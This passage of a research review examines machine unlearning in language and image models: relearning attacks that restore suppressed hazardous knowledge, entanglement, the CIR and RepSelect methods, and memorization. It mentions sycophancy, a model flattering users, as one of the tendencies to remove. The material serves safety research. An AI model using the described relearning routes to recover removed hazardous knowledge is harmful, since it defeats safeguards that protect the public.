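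SimNPO's resistance in the larger model may also come partly from general damage, since a model that answers worse overall may leak less. SimNPO lowered that model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the detail removed, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5. On this evidence, the clearest benefit of aiming at the right weights in the larger model is less collateral damage.

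LACUNA omits an important comparison with an oracle aimed at the wrong weights. Its oracle differs from SimNPO in both objective and aim, and it changes far fewer weights. Any of these differences could explain why fewer addresses leaked. Lee and colleagues included this control but didn't test relearning, so neither study isolates the effect of aim on whether unlearning lasts. Running gradient difference on an equally large random set of LACUNA's weights, then repeating the attack, would come close to isolating that effect.

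The attack was also milder than Deeb and Roger's, because it retrained the model on profiles that nobody had tried to unlearn and so tested the suppression less directly. The storage was artificial too, since real training doesn't assign a subject to 5% of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues accept that dense models may not store memories very locally. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, which a later section examines.

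Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, offer some evidence from knowledge stored in the ordinary way. In two open models, they found hundreds of MLP vectors that each seemed to encode a particular concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, while directly damaging the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. This supports targeting the weights that store the knowledge, but the researchers selected concepts for which they could find such a vector, and knowledge without a clear vector of its own may behave differently.

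### Why selective changes might last longer

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, give a mechanical reason why aim could affect permanence. A weight *W*ᵢⱼ multiplies an incoming activity *x*ⱼ, so its gradient during any later training is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) · xⱼ,

where *y*ᵢ is the sum that the weight contributes to. If *x*ⱼ is zero throughout the retraining text, the gradient is zero and the weight stays where unlearning left it. Changes to weights that are active only on forgotten material should therefore survive retraining on harmless text. Changes to weights that both kinds of text use are exposed to it.

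Chen and colleagues turned this into a pruning method. Each weight's score is its size times the ratio of its input's activity on the forget set to that on the retain set. A weight of 0.5 with an input of 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text scores 2 for forgetting, and 0.125 when the ratio is reversed. The method zeroes the weights that rank high for forgetting, with a penalty for those that rank high for retention.

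They tested it on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows extraction strength on the forgotten answers before and after retraining. The top row shows a model that never saw the forget set.

| Method | General performance after unlearning | Before retraining | After retraining on retained data | After retraining on both kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on forget set | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
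| Gradient difference | 0.498 | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| Selective pruning by Chen and colleagues | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 |

Retraining the RMU model on retained data alone raised its extraction strength from 0.105 to 0.412. Adding forgotten answers to the retraining data raised it to 0.742. The model in the top row barely changed under the same treatment, so the rise cannot come from learning the answers afresh. The pruned model recovered far less, even when retraining included forgotten answers and so reactivated the weights meant to stay inactive.

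Chen and colleagues scored 30 unlearned models on how well their changes targeted the weights important for forgetting and avoided those important for retention. Models with higher scores tended to regain less knowledge, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The correlation was −0.36 for the distance the weights had moved from their original values, which some researchers had proposed makes unlearning last longer. Without the models made with Chen and colleagues' own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. But the score mostly separates methods that change a few selected weights from those that change nearly all of them, and it is much less reliable for ranking methods within the second group.

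Unlearning methods that change many weights can also become more durable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a loss that targets the minor components of a model's activity, the directions in which it varies least. When this loss was combined with RMU, retraining recovered less of the removed knowledge, both on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and on the years of events. So unlearning can also target particular directions in the activity, without picking out individual weights.

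Selective pruning is less convincing on hazardous knowledge than on invented authors. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it lowered the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 58.3% to 42.9%, and retraining on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back. RMU lowered the score to 47.9%, but the same retraining raised it to 55.2%. However, pruning also cut the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU barely changed it. The pruned model also still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on the cybersecurity questions.

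## How much does overlap with harmless knowledge matter?

Even knowledge that depends on very few weights is hard to remove if it is entangled with knowledge the model should keep, meaning the two share weights or representations. Entanglement probably helps explain why selective pruning lowered the Qwen model's MMLU score so much.

Counting the neurons that store a fact doesn't show how much other knowledge would be lost by deleting them. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons stores 500 facts and uses ten neurons for each, so that every fact is equally concentrated. Each of fact A's neurons also serves one other fact, a different one each time. Deleting A's neurons would remove a tenth of the neurons used by each of ten other facts, which a distributed network would probably tolerate. Each of fact B's neurons serves 40 other facts. If all ten neurons serve the same 40 facts, deleting them wipes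 out all 40. If each neuron serves a different 40, 400 facts lose a tenth of their neurons.

### Similar knowledge suffers most

Overlap can also be a matter of degree. In a linear model, the prediction for an item with features *x* is x · θ, where θ holds the weights. Gradient ascent on a forgotten item *x*_f moves θ along *x*_f, so the prediction for a kept item *x*_q shifts in proportion to x_q · x_f. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared the result with a model retrained without the forgotten item. They proved that, with enough data, the extra squared error on a kept item grows with

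(x_q · x_f)².

If all items have length 1, the damage to an item with an overlap of 0.8 is 16 times the damage to one with an overlap of 0.2. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern. A model made to forget the handwritten digit 9 lost the most accuracy on the digits it represented most like a 9.

Training on a retain set repairs only part of this damage. Dolgova and Stich also analyzed a method that assigns random labels to the items to be forgotten while training on the kept ones. In their simplified setting, training on every kept item eventually restores the right predictions for those items, but not for new items that partly resemble the forgotten ones. A model can therefore do well on its retain set and still have lost related knowledge that isn't in the set.

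Language models show the same tendency. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports larger losses on retained examples whose representations lie closer to the forget set. In *GONE* (2026), after unlearning, the probability of the right answer differed by 10% between the quarter of kept facts most similar to the forgotten ones and the quarter least similar.

Overlap with harmless facts makes it harder to suppress dangerous ones without damaging harmless knowledge, but overlap among the dangerous facts may make them easier to suppress together. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that a model recalled facts more easily if they had many strong connections to other facts, but that these facts were the least likely to survive unlearning by gradient ascent. The suggested reason is that unlearning each fact also disturbs the weights it shares with the others.

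*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition under which no single small update can make the model forget enough without hurting performance on the retain set. The condition clearly holds if the forget and retain sets are identical. But it applies only to one step at a time, so it does not rule out a better solution further from the current weights, such as resetting all three weights in the toxin example.

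### Varying the model and nothing else

Facts that overlap more with others may also be more common or easier to learn, so comparing facts within one model is weak evidence that overlap itself affects how hard they are to remove. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) varied overlap, which they call entanglement, by choosing different sets of 3,000 images for a classifier to forget. Every unlearning method they tried did worse on the more entangled sets. However, the sets contained different images, so other differences between them may have contributed to this result.

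Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia text, about 3.7% of which was on biology. To separate biology from the rest, they used selective gradient masking, which lets biology articles update only a small reserved part of the network. They trained one model without masking and applied masking to the others for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

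Their main measure of entanglement, which comes from Zhao and colleagues, divides the spread within two groups of texts by the distance between the groups. Each text is a point, given by the model's average activity in its last layer. In a one-dimensional example, a group at 0 and 2 and another at 8 and 10 have a score of 0.125. Moving the second group to 2 and 4 raises the score to 2, because the groups are much closer but just as spread out. On this measure and two others, biology became more separate from the other topics as masking increased, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

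Wybitul and colleagues then made each model unlearn biology in three ways. The first, weighted gradient ascent, is a form of gradient difference that pushes hardest on the words the model predicts most confidently. The second, weight divergence regularization, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. The third was RMU. They compared the models once the prediction loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability of the right next token had fallen by about a third. The table shows how much more the unmasked model lost than the most separated models.

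| Unlearning method | Loss on retained topics | Loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as much | Slightly more |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

The results for weight divergence regularization are uncertain because the error ranges overlapped. That method never trains on the forget set, which may be why separating biology helped it less. RMU damaged all the models so little that its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. Medicine, chemistry and earth science are a harder test than the other topics because they are close to biology and the unlearning methods did not train on them.

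This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage. But as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, masking may have changed other properties of the models too. Localization is the most obvious candidate, since the same training pushes biology into a small part of the network. The experiment also had only one model at each level of masking, and the relation between entanglement and collateral damage was not smooth. Under RMU, for example, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated models, although its biology was still highly entangled. The experiment did not test relearning, so it does not show whether lower entanglement also makes unlearning last longer.

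### Removing the shared part of an update

Developers usually work with a model that is already trained, so they cannot choose how much its dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap. They can still try to limit unlearning to what is specific to the forget set. Selecting individual weights is a crude way to do this, because one weight can carry both shared and specific information. Some newer methods select directions in the model's activations instead.

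*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) shows why this might help. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Sondej and Yang calculated the weight update that would unlearn the fact that Paris is the capital of France. It was 84% similar to the update for Madrid and Spain, but only about 10% similar to the update for the fact that water contains hydrogen. The sentences about Paris and Madrid have the same form and involve the idea of a capital, so much of the update for Paris has nothing to do with France.

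The overlap arises because a weight's update is proportional to the activity entering it. An update for one fact therefore changes the output for another by an amount proportional to a · a′, where *a* and *a*′ are the activities entering the weight matrix for the two facts. Suppose the activity is (10, 1, 0) for Paris and (10, 0, 1) for Madrid. The first position is the shared part. An update for Paris then changes the output by 101 units for Paris and 100 for Madrid. If we first remove the shared part from the activity used in the update, leaving (0, 1, 0), the update changes the output by 1 unit for Paris and none for Madrid. It has to be about 100 times larger to have the same effect on Paris, but it still doesn't change the output for Madrid.

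CIR finds the shared part by principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It works as follows:

1. Run the forget set through the model, recording the activity entering each MLP matrix and the gradient at its output.
2. Find the average and the main components of the activities, and do the same for the gradients. Sondej and Yang settled on 24 components for activities and 36 for gradients.
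3. Subtract the part of each activity and gradient that lies along these directions.
4. Calculate the weight update from what remains and apply it.
5. Find the components again after each pass through the forget set, because they drift as the model changes.

CIR thus treats whatever is common across the forget set as irrelevant. This is reasonable for separate facts, but Sondej and Yang point out that it may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, where the harmful part may itself be common across the set.

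They combined CIR with a new loss, MLP breaking, which pushes each MLP block's output until it is at right angles to the original output. They tested it on selected WMDP questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then retrained the model on other facts from the same field. On biology, CIR lowered accuracy after retraining 80 times as much as the best alternative did, even though they let CIR raise the loss on ordinary text by only 0.1% and the alternatives by 3%. The ratio is so high mainly because the alternatives barely lowered accuracy.

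*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports more informative figures from a separate test on the same model. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | MMLU after unlearning cybersecurity / biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
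| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 52.8% / 45.5% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% | 64.1% / 63.7% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% | 61.8% / 58.7% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 65.0% / 64.8% |

CIR prevented nearly all of the damage to MMLU with either loss. Its effect on permanence was large with MLP breaking but small with RMU, and even with the best combination, the cybersecurity score still rose from 20.2% to 37.2%.

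### Why would selective updates last?

Much like Chen and colleagues, Sondej and Yang argue that ordinary unlearning mostly damages representations that harmful and harmless text share, so retraining on related text repairs them. In their 50 unlearning runs, forgetting survived retraining if it happened before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, while later forgetting was usually reversible. However, they chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest value that fit this pattern, so the threshold needs testing on other models and data.

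*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* argues that CIR's design does not strictly follow from this account, and offers another explanation based on curvature, which is how sharply the retraining loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. In a simplified model, the share of an unlearning change that remains after *T* steps of retraining is about

e^(−ηλT),

where η is the step size and λ the curvature. If ηλT is 3, only 5% of the change remains, but if it is 0.1, 90% remains. CIR may work because it avoids directions with high curvature. The two accounts favor similar directions, since common components tend to have high curvature. But on the curvature account, a change could last because retraining corrects it slowly, whether or not harmless knowledge depends on that direction.

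### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, develop CIR into a simpler method that needs only one update:

1. Train a small temporary add-on to the model on the forget set, to bring out the unwanted behavior.
2. Run the forget set through the model once and add up the gradients for each MLP matrix without changing any weights.
3. Use singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, to find the 512 strongest directions in the total gradient.
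4. Weaken each of these directions in proportion to its strength, on both the input and output sides of the matrix.
5. Apply the filtered gradient as a single update and discard the add-on.

CIR removes the common directions completely, but RepSelect only weakens them. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512 keeps a tenth of its strength on each side, so its contribution to the update falls to a hundredth of the original. The directions that dominated the original gradient then contribute less than the weaker ones.

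Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on Llama 3.1, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. They tried to remove knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and famous people, as well as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users) and responses about animal abuse. Every method was allowed the same small change in the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. After retraining, RepSelect had lowered the probability of the unwanted answers more than the best of five alternatives in all 15 combinations of model and target. Its reductions were 4 to 40 times as large, with a median of 10.

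For biology in Llama, the original model gave the right answers a probability of 16.8% after the same retraining, compared with 14.8% for the best alternative and 3.8% for RepSelect. RepSelect lowered the MMLU score by only 0.2 points. Retraining on general biology text or unrelated Wikipedia text brought back almost none of the removed knowledge. The alternatives did poorly partly because they had removed very little within the limit on changes to Wikipedia predictions. But even when the researchers relaxed that limit thirtyfold, the probability stayed above 11% for every alternative.

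It is less clear that RepSelect works by avoiding entangled directions. Sondej and colleagues found that the 50 strongest directions in Llama's activity on the biology forget set account for 36% of the variation in its activity on retained text, so changing them would affect a lot of harmless knowledge. These directions correspond to common words and broad terms such as "virus", and retraining also concentrates its changes in them. But the ten strongest directions account for 19.3% of the variation on the forget set and only 4.5% on retained text, a ratio of 4.3. For the weakest directions they analyzed, the ratio is 1.4. Relative to retained text, the strong directions RepSelect suppresses are therefore more characteristic of the forget set than the weaker ones it uses. This fits the curvature explanation at least as well as the entanglement one.

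A later variant addresses entanglement more directly. It uses retained text to find the strongest directions and weakens them according to the square of their strength, so the update avoids the directions that matter most for retained knowledge. When directions were weakened this strongly, finding them with retained text instead of the forget set gave better results on famous people and both tendencies in all three models, but made little difference on WMDP. Sondej and colleagues now recommend this variant.

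Both methods have so far removed only small collections of facts. RepSelect's biology test covered 189 questions, and its retraining used 282 short sentences, far less than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. Sondej and Yang expect that making a model safe in biology or cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. A forget set that covers more of a field is likely to include more general knowledge of that field, and this may make it harder to find directions that aren't also used for harmless knowledge.

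## Which kinds of knowledge are concentrated and which are spread out?

A forget set that covers a whole field contains several kinds of knowledge. Some of it may be text that the model can recite word for word, and some is isolated facts, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Other facts explain and support one another and together make up knowledge of the field. Using any of them also takes general skills such as reasoning or programming. Experiments suggest that networks store these kinds of knowledge differently, depending largely on how much each has in common with the rest of the training data.

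### Exceptions that fit no pattern

A memorized wrong label is about as isolated as knowledge can be. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "truck", nothing the network learns about cats or trucks predicts that label, so the network has to memorize it for that picture. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, mislabeled 10% of a set of training images and trained classifiers until the classifiers reproduced nearly all the labels, right and wrong.

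To test whether a particular layer stored the wrong labels a network had learned for mislabeled images, researchers reset that layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer only on correctly labeled images. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce those labels.

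The researchers then searched for individual neurons in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Take an image to which the network gives its training label.
2. Use gradients to find the neuron whose removal should raise the loss on this image most, while raising the average loss on other images least.
3. Switch that neuron off.
4. Repeat until the network's answer changes.

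In most layers, a "neuron" here means a channel, a group of neurons that detect the same feature in different parts of the image. On average, changing the network's answer took 5.1 removals for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. The neurons were scattered over several layers, which were much the same for both kinds of image. Removing the neurons for a mislabeled image also did less damage to the network's accuracy on the rest of the training set.

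The figure of five neurons probably overstates how compactly the network stores an exception. When a cat is mislabeled "truck", its features still favor the answer "cat", so removing a little of the support for "truck" may be enough to change the answer. A correctly labeled cat has support from everything the network learned from other cats. The count therefore partly measures how easily an answer changes, and much of a memory can survive that change.

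Maini and colleagues also tried to choose where these memories are stored in advance, with a method called example-tied dropout. In each layer, some neurons stay active for every image, and each image also has a small set of its own that is active only when that image comes up in training. After training, they switch off all the image-specific neurons. The table shows accuracy before and after this step.

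| Image collection | Wrong labels reproduced | Correctly labeled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The network lost nearly all the exceptions and became slightly better at classifying new images. Most of the other images it lost were ambiguous, unusual, or already mislabeled in the original collection. So the image-specific neurons held atypical examples as well as deliberate errors, while the shared neurons were enough to classify typical images. Memorization sinks, covered in a later section, apply a similar idea to language models.

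### A few neurons or the whole model?

Image generators can memorize whole pictures. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. For a few hundred known prompts, version 1.4 nearly reproduces a training image, or parts of one, whatever noise it starts from.

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for memorization in the layers that pass information from the prompt to the image. Their method, NeMo, first switches off neurons that are unusually active for a memorized prompt, until the model no longer starts forming the same picture every time. It then switches them back on in turn, leaving off only those that would bring back the memorized image.

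To stop the model from copying a training image, a median of four neurons had to be switched off if the copy was exact, and 21 if it matched only the general composition. For 28 of the exact copies, one neuron was enough. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the median similarity between the model's outputs and the training images it had copied exactly from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. Image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed, even with 750 neurons off.

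One neuron can't hold a detailed picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the model carry it out. Some neurons trigger copying for more than one prompt. Two of them, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the prompts that produced exact copies.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether the pictures were still in the model after such pruning. They adjusted the numerical form of a memorized prompt by gradient descent for 50 steps to find an input that would reproduce the image. After NeMo, the model reproduced 20% of the memorized images from their original prompts and 99% from the adjusted inputs. After Wanda, a method that prunes individual weights in other layers, the figures were 0% and 72%. The same 50-step search almost never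 reproduced images that the model had not memorized, and doing so reliably took more than 500 steps. The pruned models must therefore still have contained most of the memorized pictures.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that these memories are not local. For one image, they started the search from 100 random inputs, and every search ended in an input that made the model reproduce the image. The resulting inputs were further apart than the random starting points, and the model's activity varied about as much among them as among prompts for different memorized images. When the researchers ran Wanda on different inputs for the same image, the sets of weights it selected overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. The overlap for NeMo looked higher, but mainly because it selected no neurons in some layers, which the measure counts as perfect agreement.

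These results show that NeMo's neurons do not store the pictures, but the pictures could still be stored compactly elsewhere. Many inputs could lead to the same small set of weights, and two patterns of activity can differ greatly while sharing a small part. Retraining every weight to produce altered pictures from the adjusted inputs reduced the share of recoverable images to 2% without lowering image quality, but training only a small add-on to the model failed. This difference makes widely distributed storage more likely, although nobody has measured the smallest set of weights that holds one of these images.

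### Repetition and wording

How often a text appears in training affects whether a model memorizes it, but where the model stores it is a separate question. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, repeating each item up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the items less strongly than models trained on 100 billion. If the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them.

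Exact repetition produced memories that depended heavily on the right cue. After 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the shorter text could almost always pick out a missing detail when the prompt included most of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. A model trained on many paraphrases of each biography did better from the name alone. Wei and colleagues did not look for the weights involved, but a fact that the model can recall from many different prompts probably has more connections to other knowledge than a fixed string of words, which would make it harder to remove cleanly.

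In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why models need many repetitions to memorize some passages and only a few to memorize others. They studied Pythia models, whose training text and intermediate weights are public. At each stage, they compared the weight changes that would help a passage with the changes that came from the rest of the training data. For passages that had appeared more than five times, the two tended to conflict, especially in the lower layers, so other training kept weakening the memory. For memorized passages that had appeared five times or fewer, the two were nearly unrelated, so the memory could last without repetition.

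A memory that other training hardly affects should also be easier to delete without damaging the rest of the model, though Eichin and colleagues did not compare the two groups on this. They found that setting about 0.002% of the weights to zero in the 1-billion-parameter model stopped it from reciting nearly all the memorized passages in their sample, while raising the loss on other passages by less than 0.1. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head could have the same effect. One head is unlikely to store dozens of unrelated passages, so it probably belongs to a general mechanism for recitation. Disabling it would then prevent recitation but leave the stored text in place.

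### Sorting weights by curvature

Mislabeled pictures and memorized passages are extreme cases. To compare them with facts and skills, researchers need a way to rank everything in a model's weights by how widely the model uses it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues used curvature for this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises along a given direction in the weights.

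The method depends on averaging curvature over many texts. Suppose one direction in the weights matters equally to 1,000 texts and has a curvature of 1 for each, so its average is also 1. Another direction matters only to one memorized text. Its curvature is 50 for that text and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.05. A small change along the second direction would ruin the model's recall of the memorized text, but the direction looks almost flat over the whole collection. Low average curvature is therefore a sign that few texts depend on a direction.

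The method works on one weight matrix *W* at a time:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through the model, recording the activities that enter the matrix and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the main directions of the activities, *v*ⱼ, and of the gradients, *u*ᵢ. Each has a strength, μⱼ or λᵢ, that shows how much the activities or gradients vary along it.
3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
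4. Estimate the curvature of each component as λᵢμⱼ. It is high only if ordinary text often activates the input direction and the loss is sensitive to the output direction.
5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to two matrices in each of three late MLP blocks of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, keeping 60% of the total curvature. The table shows how much of its original performance the edited model kept on selected tests.

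| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Although the edit did not target any particular passage, it reduced exact recitation of historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%, compared with 60.0% for an unlearning method trained on other memorized passages. Memorized passages in general therefore depend on little-used directions, at least in these layers. The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 20%.

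Facts were between recitation and reasoning in how concentrated they were, and rarer facts seem to be more concentrated. The model's accuracy barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest relations tested. The frequency ranking was only approximate because it came from an earlier model with different training data. Still, facts that come up in many contexts appear to rely more on shared directions, and rare facts on directions that little else uses.

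Arithmetic is a skill, but surprisingly it behaved more like a memory. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many sums, or that exact calculation may need precise mechanisms that ordinary text rarely uses. In either case, a skill can be fairly concentrated if it is specialized enough.

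Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found a similar pattern in small image classifiers, but it depended on the layer. They added 500 images of noise with random labels to the training set. When they kept only the 45 highest-curvature directions in the first layer, the network kept nearly all its accuracy on real photographs but gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their assigned labels. In the last layer, no cutoff separated accuracy on photographs from memorization of the noise labels. In another experiment, with wrong labels on 10% of the photographs, the separation in a late layer was clearer when the researchers measured curvature only on correctly labeled images. A developer who measures curvature on text full of the unwanted material may therefore protect some of what the edit should remove.

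Sorting by curvature identifies rare knowledge of every kind, dangerous or not. Bernstein and colleagues stress that the method cannot delete chosen items, and Merullo and colleagues expect memorized text to resurface after further training. In the invented example, retraining on ordinary text hardly moves weights along a direction with an average curvature of 0.05. But the curvature is 50 for the memorized text itself, so retraining on that text could quickly restore anything the edit had weakened but not removed.

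### Which hazards depend on facts and which on skill?

A field such as virology probably spans much of the range in Merullo and colleagues' table. Its basic ideas appear in many texts and support much of medicine and biology, so they probably depend on shared directions. Its specialist details are rarer, and the results for rare facts suggest that they are easier to separate from the rest. Nobody has yet traced a whole field this way, but the success of O'Brien and colleagues' data filtering suggests that a model can at least do without the specialist details.

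Much of that specialist part is also arbitrary, in that it is hard to infer from other knowledge. A model can infer that a larger dose of a poison is more harmful, but it usually can't infer how a particular laboratory experiment turned out. Where a hazard depends on many such results, deleting them should reduce what the model can do.

Breaking into computers depends much more on skill. In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported a test of its models on about 7,000 entry points to open-source software, with results graded on five levels of severity. Two earlier Claude models each caused only one crash at the third level. Claude Mythos Preview reached the highest level by taking full control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in areas such as code and reasoning.

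This suggests that a developer could delete many facts about known attacks and leave most of the ability in place, although the model may still have needed some knowledge of security, and its training text presumably included plenty. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that an attacker has to find a weakness and then develop a way to exploit it. Removing either ability would hamper an attack, but both involve understanding what a program will do with unusual input, which programmers also need to fix bugs. Merullo and colleagues' edit left OLMo's score on a set of computer science questions almost unchanged, at 26.3% compared with 26.1%, while its score on mathematics questions from the same exam fell from 23.4% to 15.8%. The result is some evidence that reasoning about computing depends on shared directions, but it is modest evidence because OLMo, with 7 billion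 parameters, can do far less in this field than Mythos Preview.

An unlearned model may fail to recall the name of an attack but still be able to carry it out by reading the code it is given. Scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions may therefore be a weaker measure of danger than scores on its biology questions.

### Working out what is missing

Deleting a fact is of limited use if the model can infer it from facts that remain. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) reports that existing unlearning methods work poorly on paraphrases and on answers that are one step of reasoning away from the deleted fact. One unlearned model still gave reworded answers a probability of up to 17.5%. The problem is greater for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for such models as removing the influence of the data to be forgotten from both the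 reasoning and the final answer, so that the model can't reconstruct the information as it reasons.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested how much removed knowledge a model can rebuild. They made three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time. Each unlearned model then had to solve programming problems that required the missing algorithm, with a time limit that ruled out slower solutions. It could run code, and after each failure another copy of the same model wrote it a diagnosis. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded.

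| Unlearned model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, and no model recovered any of the other nine. All 11 were among the 12 that a programming site rated as easier, and no model recovered any of the six it rated as harder. Gemma recovered Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths in 88.3% of attempts. No model recovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices without a hint, though Gemma succeeded in 88.3% of attempts when given step-by-step instructions.

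The successes may overstate the models' ability to reinvent an algorithm, because unlearning may have left part of it in the weights. Some failures after unlearning may have occurred because the models could no longer use the algorithm's name as a cue, even though they still knew the algorithm. When the researchers stopped models from writing the name, without changing any weights, the average success rate fell by 23 percentage points. The models were also small, so stronger ones could well reinvent more algorithms.

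Algorithms are unusually easy to rebuild because a model can run its code and see at once whether it works. Feedback from another copy of the same model raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 20.5% to 30.1%, though it did not increase the number of algorithms recovered. Software exploits offer similarly quick feedback, but a model can't check a recovered laboratory result unless someone runs the experiment. Deletion should therefore work best for arbitrary facts that are slow to check, and worst for methods that a model can derive and test by itself.

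### Looking up what is missing

A model can also get deleted knowledge from a document, and the step-by-step hints show how useful that can be. Both the edited OLMo and the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues could still use a supplied text. Removing knowledge from the weights barely affects a model's ability to read and apply instructions.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, whose method for confining knowledge to removable modules is described later, argue that removal is still worthwhile because a user would then have to supply large amounts of virology text, which the developer of a closed model can notice and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. The user would also have to pay for the model to process perhaps millions of tokens. That cost applies to any model, but monitoring works only while the developer controls access. Someone who has downloaded the weights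 can connect the model to a library of papers unobserved, so for open models the benefit of removal depends more on how hard the missing material is to find.

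## Does knowledge become more concentrated as models grow?

Almost all the removal experiments described so far used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Knowledge could become more or less concentrated as models grow. A larger network has more neurons, so more features could each have their own neuron. But it also learns more features, which could use up the added neurons, so that features still share neurons as before.

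### Reading a feature from a few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, compared seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven learned from the same text in the same order, so differences between them mostly reflect size. The smallest has 12,288 MLP neurons and the largest has 524,288.

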